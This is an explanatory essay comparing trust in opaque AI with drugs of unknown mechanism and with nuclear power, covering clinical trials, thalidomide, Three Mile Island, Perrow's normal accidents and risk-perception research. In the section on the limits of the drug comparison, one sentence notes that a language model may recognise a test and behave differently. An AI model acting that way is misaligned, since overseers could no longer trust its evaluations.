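Researchers have proposed many explanations for how lithium treats bipolar disorder. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed manic patients, and it is still among the best treatments for the disorder. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review candidate mechanisms that involve cell signalling, the immune system and biological rhythms, and conclude that researchers have not fully worked out which of them matter. One theory is that lithium works by blocking a signalling molecule called cyclic AMP. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* questions this theory, even though its author's own laboratory helped to develop it. If that were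 the main mechanism, chemists should have been able to make more precise drugs with the same benefit, and they have not. This is suggestive evidence against the theory, although a precise drug can fail for other reasons.

Doctors know more about how to use lithium safely than about why it works. The kidneys remove it from the body, and the effective level in the blood is close to the toxic level, so patients have regular blood tests. Ibuprofen and some diuretics can raise the level, and doctors can warn patients about them without knowing how lithium steadies mood.

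For a long time, researchers' best guess was that paracetamol (acetaminophen) relieves pain by blocking in the brain the same enzymes that aspirin blocks throughout the body. Researchers later found that the body converts some of it into a substance called AM404, which acts on pain pathways in the brain. In 2025 a team in Jerusalem reported, from experiments on rats, that AM404 also blocks pain signals in nerves outside the brain. Nobody knows how much each effect contributes to relieving a person's headache.

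Pharmacologists understand how paracetamol poisons people much better than how it works as a medicine. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic substance, which it neutralises with glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the toxin then destroys liver cells. Researchers worked this out in the 1970s, which led to an antidote that replenishes the glutathione.

### How many drugs lack an explanation

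*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) cites reports that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target, the molecule in the body through which a drug acts, and that up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. The team used software to predict targets from the drugs' chemistry. According to *Identification and Validation of Carbonic Anhydrase II as the First Target*, which summarises the study, 352 of 1,431 drugs had no target in the databases, and the software predicted one for 308 of these. Most of the predicted targets were already in the scientific literature, so much of the apparent ignorance came from incomplete databases. Only 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration remained without a target.

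In a more recent count of new drugs approved from 2013 to 2023, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 drugs approved in the United States (8 per cent) and 12 of 424 approved by the European Medicines Agency (3 per cent). Of the 49 American cases, 32 were drugs that only the FDA had approved in that period, so the gap may come more from which products each agency handled than from any difference in standards.

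These percentages also depend on what counts as an explanation. Propofol has a known target, but that does not explain how it removes consciousness. Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* compares knowing a target to knowing the parts of a watch without knowing how they work together. Peter Imming, a pharmaceutical chemist interviewed in Lewis's *Mystery Mechanisms*, said that not many drugs would be left if doctors threw out all those with unknown molecular mechanisms. The claim that medicine is full of black boxes is therefore closer to the truth if it means that nobody can follow a drug's effect all the way from molecule to patient, and misleading if it means that nobody knows what the drugs act on.

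### What regulators ask for instead

*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the FDA does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* reports that the official label for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has listed its mechanism as unknown.

The company has to provide evidence from trials. After laboratory and animal tests, it usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find doses they can tolerate (phase 1). It then looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients (phase 2). In phase 3, it randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment.

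Random assignment allows a trial to show that a drug works even when nobody knows how. It makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody has thought of, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the drug. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 150 relapse, while 1,000 take a placebo and 200 relapse. The difference is 5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is √(0.15 × 0.85/1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,000), or about 1.7 points. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about three trials out of a thousand.

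In a Danish trial published in 1970, doctors studied 84 women who had been stable on lithium for at least a year, switching 39 of them to a placebo and keeping the other 45 on lithium. Within five months, 21 of the women on the placebo had relapsed, and none of those on lithium had. Stopping lithium suddenly may itself have caused some of the relapses, but the result was hard to dismiss, and it did not depend on any theory of how lithium works.

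Trials are also a severe test of theories. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, including about half of those that reach phase 3, although companies usually had a plausible reason to expect them to work.

Regulators approve a particular product, made in a particular way, for a stated use at stated doses. The label defines these limits, much as an operating domain does for an aircraft system. Regulators also keep collecting reports of harm, because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, the same 3/p rule that applies to driverless cars rules out only rates above about one in a thousand, so the drug could still harm many people if millions take it.

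### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It advertised the drug as remarkably safe, and many women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to short or missing limbs in newborns. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide. When a company applied to sell the drug there in September 1960, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Her doubts came first from the company's poor data and then from reports of nerve damage in adults, before she knew about the birth defects.

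American law already required companies to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices, and his reform bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments became law that October. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The law also introduced rules on patients' consent to trials and on reporting side effects.

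Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy would not have kept it off the market. Tests on pregnant animals might have, if the company had chosen a susceptible species; rats and mice are largely resistant to the damage. But the efficacy rule did remove many useless medicines. The FDA applied it to some 3,400 products already on sale and by 1984 had found 1,051 of them ineffective.

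Researchers did not identify the protein through which thalidomide causes birth defects until 2010. By then the FDA had approved the drug for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent its use in pregnancy. Doctors could use it again because they knew whom it helped and whom it harmed.

### London's argument for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already puts demonstrated accuracy above explanation, and is right to. He wrote that people expect experts to justify their advice by citing causes, and that this is reasonable for structural engineers, who can calculate the load on a bridge and explain each choice. Medical knowledge of causes is far less complete. Doctors also often treat patients who differ from those in clinical trials, and they rely on judgments they could not fully explain.

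London added that trusting a good explanation can be dangerous. For most of a century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials then showed that less drastic operations worked as well. He concluded that where knowledge of causes is poor, evidence that a method works should count for more than an explanation of why it works. He called it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler but less accurate system without evidence of some benefit that makes up for its extra errors.

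A standard argument against opaque systems is based on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Surprisingly, it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than others, because hospitals gave them intensive care straight away and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replied that the network was right about who dies given the usual care, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question.

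This is a good reply, but somebody first has to notice the problem. Researchers noticed it here because they had also trained a readable set of rules on the same data, and one rule treated asthma as lowering the risk. They decided not to use the network because it might have learned other such patterns that they could not see.

London's position is also stricter than the phrase "accuracy over explanation" suggests. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to tasks for which tests had shown it to be accurate, as they restrict drugs to stated uses. He also wanted trials comparing patient outcomes with those under existing care, and continued checks as conditions change. A program that looks for signs of disease in photographs of the retina can meet these conditions, but a general chatbot that answers any medical question cannot, at least as companies now sell it.

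### What doctors do with an answer

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for banning all opaque systems. But they argue that it does not settle which system to prefer, because patients benefit only if doctors use a system's output well. Some pathologists, for example, want software only to point out suspicious areas, which they then examine themselves. For them, knowing why the software picked an area may matter more than having the most accurate software. Doctors may also ignore accurate advice that they do not understand.

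Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 85 per cent of cases correctly, an opaque system 95 per cent and a readable one 92 per cent. Doctors follow the opaque system in 40 per cent of cases and the readable one in 90 per cent, and use their own judgment in the rest. If the cases in which they follow the system are typical, they are right 89 per cent of the time with the opaque system (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85) and 91 per cent with the readable one (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.85). If they followed both equally often, they would be right more often with the opaque system.

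In *Fear the Black Box*, Berjon argues that a doctor who reaches an unexpected diagnosis can give reasons that colleagues can check, but when software reaches one, it may be hard to tell an insight from a bug. Berjon still thinks clinical trials can make unexplained decisions acceptably safe.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that people usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that simple models often do as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age and blood pressure. Being able to read a model also helps researchers find mistakes in the data and improve the next version. If she is right, the choice that London describes will arise less often, and mostly with images and text.

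Trials can settle part of this dispute, because a trial that measures patients' health also includes the effects of how doctors react to the software. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists read mammograms either in the usual way or with a learned system that rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. With the system, they found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12 per cent less common. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase. The trial did not require anyone to explain how the network works. London and his critics could both accept its result, which applies only to that system used in that way.

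### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the practice of using answers before anyone can explain them. This can be sensible, and Zittrain thinks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and he dates its explanation to 1995. Most pharmacologists would date it to 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. The 1995 work showed how aspirin blocks the enzyme involved, so the explanation seems to have come in stages.

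Zittrain worries about running up this debt through machine learning, partly because without a theory it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases, including inputs designed to deceive it. Researchers have altered pictures of skin lesions so that a classifier confidently gave the wrong diagnosis, and a dishonest clinic could do the same to collect insurance payments. Drugs face no such opponents, except perhaps bacteria and tumours that evolve resistance. Zittrain also fears that companies will be satisfied with answers and that universities will lose the data and the incentive to look for explanations.

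His most distinctive concern is about systems that interact. In 2011 a used biology book appeared on Amazon for about $1.7 million. One seller always set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $50 book reaches $1.7 million after 44 rounds. This example supports only part of his argument, since both rules were simple and the trouble came from combining them. Because the rules were simple, a biologist could later work out what had happened with a little arithmetic. Doing the same for thousands of interacting neural networks would be much harder.

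Medicine has the same problem with combinations of drugs. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, too many to test each one in a trial, and some patients take five or six drugs at once. Zittrain notes that doctors often discover bad interactions only when patients are harmed.

Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985. The liver normally breaks it down so fast that little reaches the heart. Some antifungal drugs and antibiotics block the enzyme that does this, and terfenadine then builds up and can cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Pharmacologists traced the effect to a potassium channel in heart cells. This allowed companies to replace terfenadine with the product that the liver makes from it, which does not have this effect, and to test new drugs for the same problem before giving them to patients. Pharmacists can predict many other interactions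 without a trial of every pair by checking which enzymes break down each drug and which ones it blocks.

### How far the comparison holds

An approved drug usually stays chemically the same, so evidence about it accumulates. Developers replace language models every few months, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. Some medicines change too. Manufacturers update flu vaccines nearly every year without repeating the large trials. Living cells produce many modern drugs, and small changes in manufacturing can alter the drugs' effects. After the maker of the anaemia drug Eprex replaced a stabilising ingredient in 1998, some 200 patients developed an immune reaction that shut down their production of red blood cells. Conversely, an AI company could keep a model fixed, as makers of some medical software do.

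Trials also rely on human bodies being broadly alike, so that results from a few thousand patients can apply to millions. Nothing comparable makes the requests people send to a chatbot alike. But bodies vary more than trials reveal. Thalidomide severely harmed embryos at doses that adults tolerated. The enzyme that converts codeine into morphine is unusually active in some people. Several children died after taking ordinary doses of codeine following throat operations, and in 2013 the FDA warned doctors not to give it to children after these operations.

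A drug is approved for a short list of uses, whereas a general-purpose language model has no such list. Doctors can legally prescribe drugs for other uses, and a 2006 study of common drugs in the United States estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions were for unapproved uses and that nearly three-quarters of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support. Still, a doctor has to write each prescription, and even an unapproved use is meant to treat an illness. Blackman's 2025 review of arguments for and against requiring explanations from medical AI finds a strong case against opaque systems that act alone and a weaker case against other opaque systems.

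Pharmacology also partly explains how drugs work, as it did for terfenadine. Schröer and Seifert (2025), in *Do GPCRs constitute the target of 30% of newly approved drugs*, sorted 1,110 drugs approved in Germany by mechanism and found that 320 inhibit enzymes and 294 act on receptors. A pharmacologist who knows a new drug's class has some idea what to expect from it. But these explanations can be wrong. In 2019 researchers used gene editing to remove the supposed targets of ten experimental cancer drugs from cancer cells, and the drugs still killed the cells. Interpretability research partly explains how neural networks work, but it has not yet produced a test as widely useful as the one for heart rhythm.

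No drug can detect that it is in a trial, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Patients can also change their behaviour when they know which treatment they are receiving. Researchers deal with this by hiding the treatment from them, but it is harder to hide a test from a model.

The comparison therefore works best for a fixed system with one job, such as reading mammograms, and worst for a general-purpose agent. Even in 2017, Scherer drew a modest lesson from it and doubted that the FDA's approach would be practical for AI.

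### What patients know and care about

Few researchers seem to have asked patients directly whether an unknown mechanism bothers them. In a Greek survey of 400 patients awaiting surgery, the most common fears included pain afterwards and not waking up. This fits the idea that people care mostly about results, but questionnaires about fear rarely ask about mechanisms.

Many patients probably think medicines are better understood than they are. Surveys suggest that at least 80 per cent of people believe a chemical imbalance causes depression, an explanation patients often received when they were prescribed antidepressants. A 2022 review led by the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff found no consistent evidence for the usual version, that low serotonin causes depression. Patients also overestimate what approval means. In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults published in 2011, 39 per cent wrongly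 believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Some trust in medicines therefore rests on mistaken beliefs about the evidence for them.

An explanation can still affect what people do. In a small trial in New Zealand, 28 people with HIV used a phone app that reminded them to take their medicines. Some had a version that also showed the estimated level of the drugs in their blood and how the drugs protected their immune cells, and this group took their medicines more reliably than the others. The trial could not show whether patients would have responded as well to an inaccurate picture.

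A known mechanism does not guarantee trust either. Scientists could explain how the mRNA vaccines against covid-19 produce immunity in far more detail than they can explain how propofol causes unconsciousness. The vaccines had also been tested in trials with tens of thousands of people. Yet by May 2023, almost a fifth of Americans had not had a dose of any covid-19 vaccine. In surveys, people who refused commonly mentioned side effects, the speed of development and distrust of the government.

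## Nuclear power, well understood and widely feared

Unlike the covid-19 vaccines, which were new when people refused them, nuclear power has supplied electricity for about seventy years, and its physics is older. In the winter of 1938–39, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how uranium atoms split, within weeks of the discovery that they do. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, after Fermi had calculated roughly how large it would have to be.

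The most important quantity in a reactor is k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Power holds steady when k is exactly 1, and operators adjust k with rods that absorb neutrons. If k were 1.001 and each generation of fissions took a ten-thousandth of a second, power would grow about 22,000-fold in a second and nobody could control it. But a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent, emerge seconds late, which stretches the average generation to about a tenth of a second. The same k then raises power by only about 1 per cent in a second. Physicists knew about these late neutrons before anyone built a reactor.

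Engineers specified commercial nuclear plants in great detail, and companies seeking a licence had to give the regulator a safety analysis that could run to thousands of pages. Nuclear power also has a good safety record. Estimates compiled by Our World in Data put it at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. If understanding a technology produced trust in it, nuclear power should be among the most trusted technologies.

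### How people rate hazards

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people in Oregon to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Their article *Rating the Risks* reports that members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and fifteen experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth.

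The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, while the other groups' ratings followed it only loosely. Lay people estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in a normal year than anything else on the list. But when asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than 25 per cent expected at least 100,000.

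The researchers also asked people to rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people chose to face it and how well science understood it. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Many of the ratings were correlated. If people thought a risk was voluntary, for example, they usually also thought it was controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces such overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores, as a school might combine algebra and geometry marks into one mathematics mark.

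Slovic's best-known account of this work, *Perception of risk* (1987), maps 81 hazards in this way, using 18 characteristics. Two factors account for most of the pattern:

- Dread risk combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits.
- Unknown risk combines harm that is new, delayed, impossible to observe, unknown to the people exposed to it, and unknown to science.

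Bicycles scored low on both factors, dread and how unknown the risk seemed. Microwave ovens seemed rather unknown in those years but not dreadful, while handguns seemed dreadful but familiar. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both factors, especially dread.

Lay people's judgments of risk were much more closely related to dread than to the unknown factor. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. This partly explains why well-established physics did not reassure them. Knowing how fission works does not make an accident smaller or give people living near a plant any control over it. People who rated nuclear power as unknown to science also evidently underestimated what physicists knew.

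The two factors explain differences between hazards better than differences between people. Slovic's team analysed group averages, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later found that the same ratings explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. The two-factor structure also doesn't hold for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested nine of the measures on Americans' views of covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For half of these, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists consistently went together.

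Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment, published that year, that comes closer to isolating the effect of dread. Researchers asked people to design an electricity supply for 2050 with half the carbon emissions, and told them the emissions and health risks of each technology. Only half of the participants saw the technologies' names, and they chose about 40 per cent less nuclear power than the others did. Both groups had the same facts about its risks, so the difference must have come from what the name brought to mind.

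Even so, public fear of radiation depends on its source. Slovic's article *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that the public worries less than experts about medical X-rays and about radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. He attributes the difference partly to trust in the people who manage a technology and to benefits people can see for themselves, and says that knowledge does not explain it in any simple way.

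### AI on the same scales

AI is hard to place on Slovic's map because recent studies mostly use his method without his full set of scales. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults about 17 tasks. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how objective each task was, how serious the risk would be if something went wrong, and how much they would want AI rather than a human to do it.

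| Task | Preferred share of AI | Perceived risk | Perceived objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 40 | 59 |
| Programming software | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 72 | 65 |
| Writing a novel | 29 | 28 | 34 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 71 | 60 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 71 | 63 |

People wanted less AI where mistakes seemed dangerous. They also wanted humans to write novels, even though they saw little risk in a bad one, probably because they thought of writing as subjective. Trust in regulators made people more willing to accept AI, apparently by raising their trust in AI itself.

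A German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered a wider range by asking 1,100 people about 71 things AI might do or cause in future. They judged how likely, risky and useful each was, and how good or bad it was overall, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. On average they saw more risk than benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares academic AI experts with the public on similar questions. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, as the experts on nuclear power had.

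These studies do not measure dread or whether people think a risk is unknown to science. AI would presumably score high on the second, given what its developers say about it. Some indirect evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose researchers found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. The researchers considered whether AI's newness alone explained this and found no support for that.

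### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was a pressurised water reactor. Water at high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. It had a relief valve to let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

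At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on both backup pipes closed after maintenance, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. With little heat leaving the system, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 per cent of full power, so it needed cooling.

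The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

After two minutes, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, as designed. The operators soon cut back the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, since they would then lose control of the pressure. Normally, a high level there also meant plenty of water in the rest of the system. This time, steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up towards the open valve. No instrument showed the water level in the core. Meanwhile, more than a hundred alarms were going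 off, and the printer that logged them fell far behind.

The main coolant pumps began to vibrate because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators shut the pumps down to protect them, and the top of the core was soon uncovered. At 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor from the next shift arrived, the crew finally closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. About half of the core melted, but engineers learned this only years later, when they could get cameras and probes inside.

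The containment building held almost all the radioactive material. People in the area received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. But two days after the accident, NRC officials feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. They were wrong, because the vessel contained almost no free oxygen. By then the governor had advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

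The operators understood the principle of the reactor and the purpose of its main parts, but they did not know what state it was in, and for two hours each reading they trusted misled them further. Unlike the opacity of a neural network, this opacity ended when investigators worked out what almost every valve and pump had done. The industry then changed its instruments, procedures and training in response.

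Some people had understood the danger beforehand. The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but his warning got lost inside the company for 13 months.

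### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow analysed Three Mile Island for the commission and developed the argument in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little time to stop and think. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so their failures rarely kill anyone, while dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

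Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way no one foresaw and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. More safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. Better management cannot solve the problem either, because complexity needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling needs strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

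Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to disprove this. On American aircraft carriers, jets land about a minute apart on a crowded deck among fuel and weapons, and most of the crew are young and soon move on. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. They found that carriers escaped his dilemma by switching between two ways of working. Rank governed routine work, but during flight operations whoever knew most about the problem took charge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and got credit for admitting mistakes. When a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in, the ship diverted its aircraft until the crew found the tool, and commended him the next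 day.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the evidence to favor the optimists, since there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for pilots to take off instead, and they believed war had begun. An officer stopped the aircraft on the runway. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide such incidents, which makes it harder to learn from them.

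The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because an earlier incident at Davis-Besse had shown how it could happen and better management would have prevented it. Perrow's answer to this kind of criticism was that plants produce many warnings, and people can tell which one mattered only after the accident. That is often true, but it is a weak defence here, since the warning described the same mistake and the remedy was a clear instruction to operators. Chernobyl also supports Hopkins, because Soviet designers already knew that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction and had not properly warned the operators.

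Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, since there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. If a plant has never had an accident, it may be less complex than it looked, or an accident may still happen.

### Putting numbers on accidents

Probabilistic risk assessment lets engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking the accident into steps that are common enough to measure separately. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works.

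Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Its first backup system fails once in 1,000 attempts. If that happens, a second takes over, which fails once in 100 attempts.

| What happens | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 |
| First fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

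The calculated rate is one meltdown per million years of operation. No one could observe such a low rate directly, but engineers can test valves and pumps thousands of times to measure how often they fail. They then use another diagram, called a fault tree, to work out from those failure rates how likely each system is to fail.

However, the calculation holds only if the second backup is just as likely to work after the first has failed. Suppose that in one case out of ten, whatever disabled the first backup, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, also disables the second. The chance that the second fails then rises from 0.01 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, and meltdowns become about eleven times as likely. The two closed valves at Three Mile Island were a failure of this kind. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in software when they tested separately written programs.

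An event tree also contains only the branches that someone thought of. Analysts can draw one for a reactor because they know what each part is for and what happens if it fails. They could draw one for the equipment and people around a language model, but the model itself would be a single box whose failure rate could be found only by testing.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the first large assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its final version, published in October 1975, estimated that an American reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation and that most meltdowns would harm few people. The NRC announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed in a reactor accident. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors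 to that from meteorites.

Critics attacked the numbers and the way the study's staff had handled comments on the draft. Congressman Morris Udall was particularly uneasy about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method as the best available but said that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because no one could quantify failures with a common cause. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also called the summary a poor description of the report, and Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe.

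On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings in a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, for example to compare two designs, where errors that affect both matter less.

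The public heard mostly the first half. Science News ran the headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the government had admitted that "some of the reassurance it had been peddling" was unfounded. The NRC told one correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for the study as a whole. A staff survey that the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing board that March had found only three uses of the study in licensing work that needed another look. The harm to the NRC's decisions was therefore small, but the agency had reassured people with a figure it could not defend, and had to withdraw it ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident.

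The accident at Three Mile Island improved the reputation of the study's method. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident involved both. The study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years is still hard to check. American reactors of the kinds it covered have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one by now would be about 22 per cent (1 − e^(−0.25)), so the record neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

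### Losing trust and regaining it

In an experiment reported in 1993, Slovic gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their area and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. Only one favourable item made a big difference to many students, and it concerned control of the plant rather than safety. In that item, a board of local citizens had received legal authority to close the plant.

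Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident happens at a definite time and makes the news, while safe operation offers no single event to report. People also find bad news more believable. And once they distrust a company, they avoid dealing with it, so they have fewer chances to learn that they were wrong.

Slovic's comparison was not entirely fair, because many of the bad items described dramatic events and many of the good ones described routine competence. In 2005, Mathew White and Richard Eiser tested specific events and general policies separately, and found that bad news had more effect than good news for events but not for policies. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food in a study published in 2004. Bad news again had more effect overall, but mostly among people without a firm view, while supporters tended to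 discount it. Trust is therefore less fragile than Slovic's result suggests among people who already have it, and an accident does more damage to trust in a technology that most people are unsure about.

These experiments measure immediate reactions to a sentence or two, but decades of American opinion on nuclear power show that support can return. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (March 2025) reports that 61 per cent of American adults favoured nuclear energy, up from 44 per cent in 2016 and one point below the 2010 record. In March 2026, Gallup found that 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure so far. Polls differ in the details, sometimes widely, as ANS's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) points out, but they show the same upward trend.

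Better public understanding of reactors does not seem to explain the latest rise in support. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that has often worked for the nuclear industry, found that Americans favoured nuclear energy more than a year earlier, although they felt less well informed about it. People who feel well informed are more likely to be in favour, but that may be because supporters read more about it. Worry about energy cannot easily explain the rise either. Bisconti Research notes that support has historically been highest when people worry about energy, but Gallup found no significant increase in such worry in 2026. The electricity demand of data centres, concern about the climate and the time since Fukushima may all have contributed.

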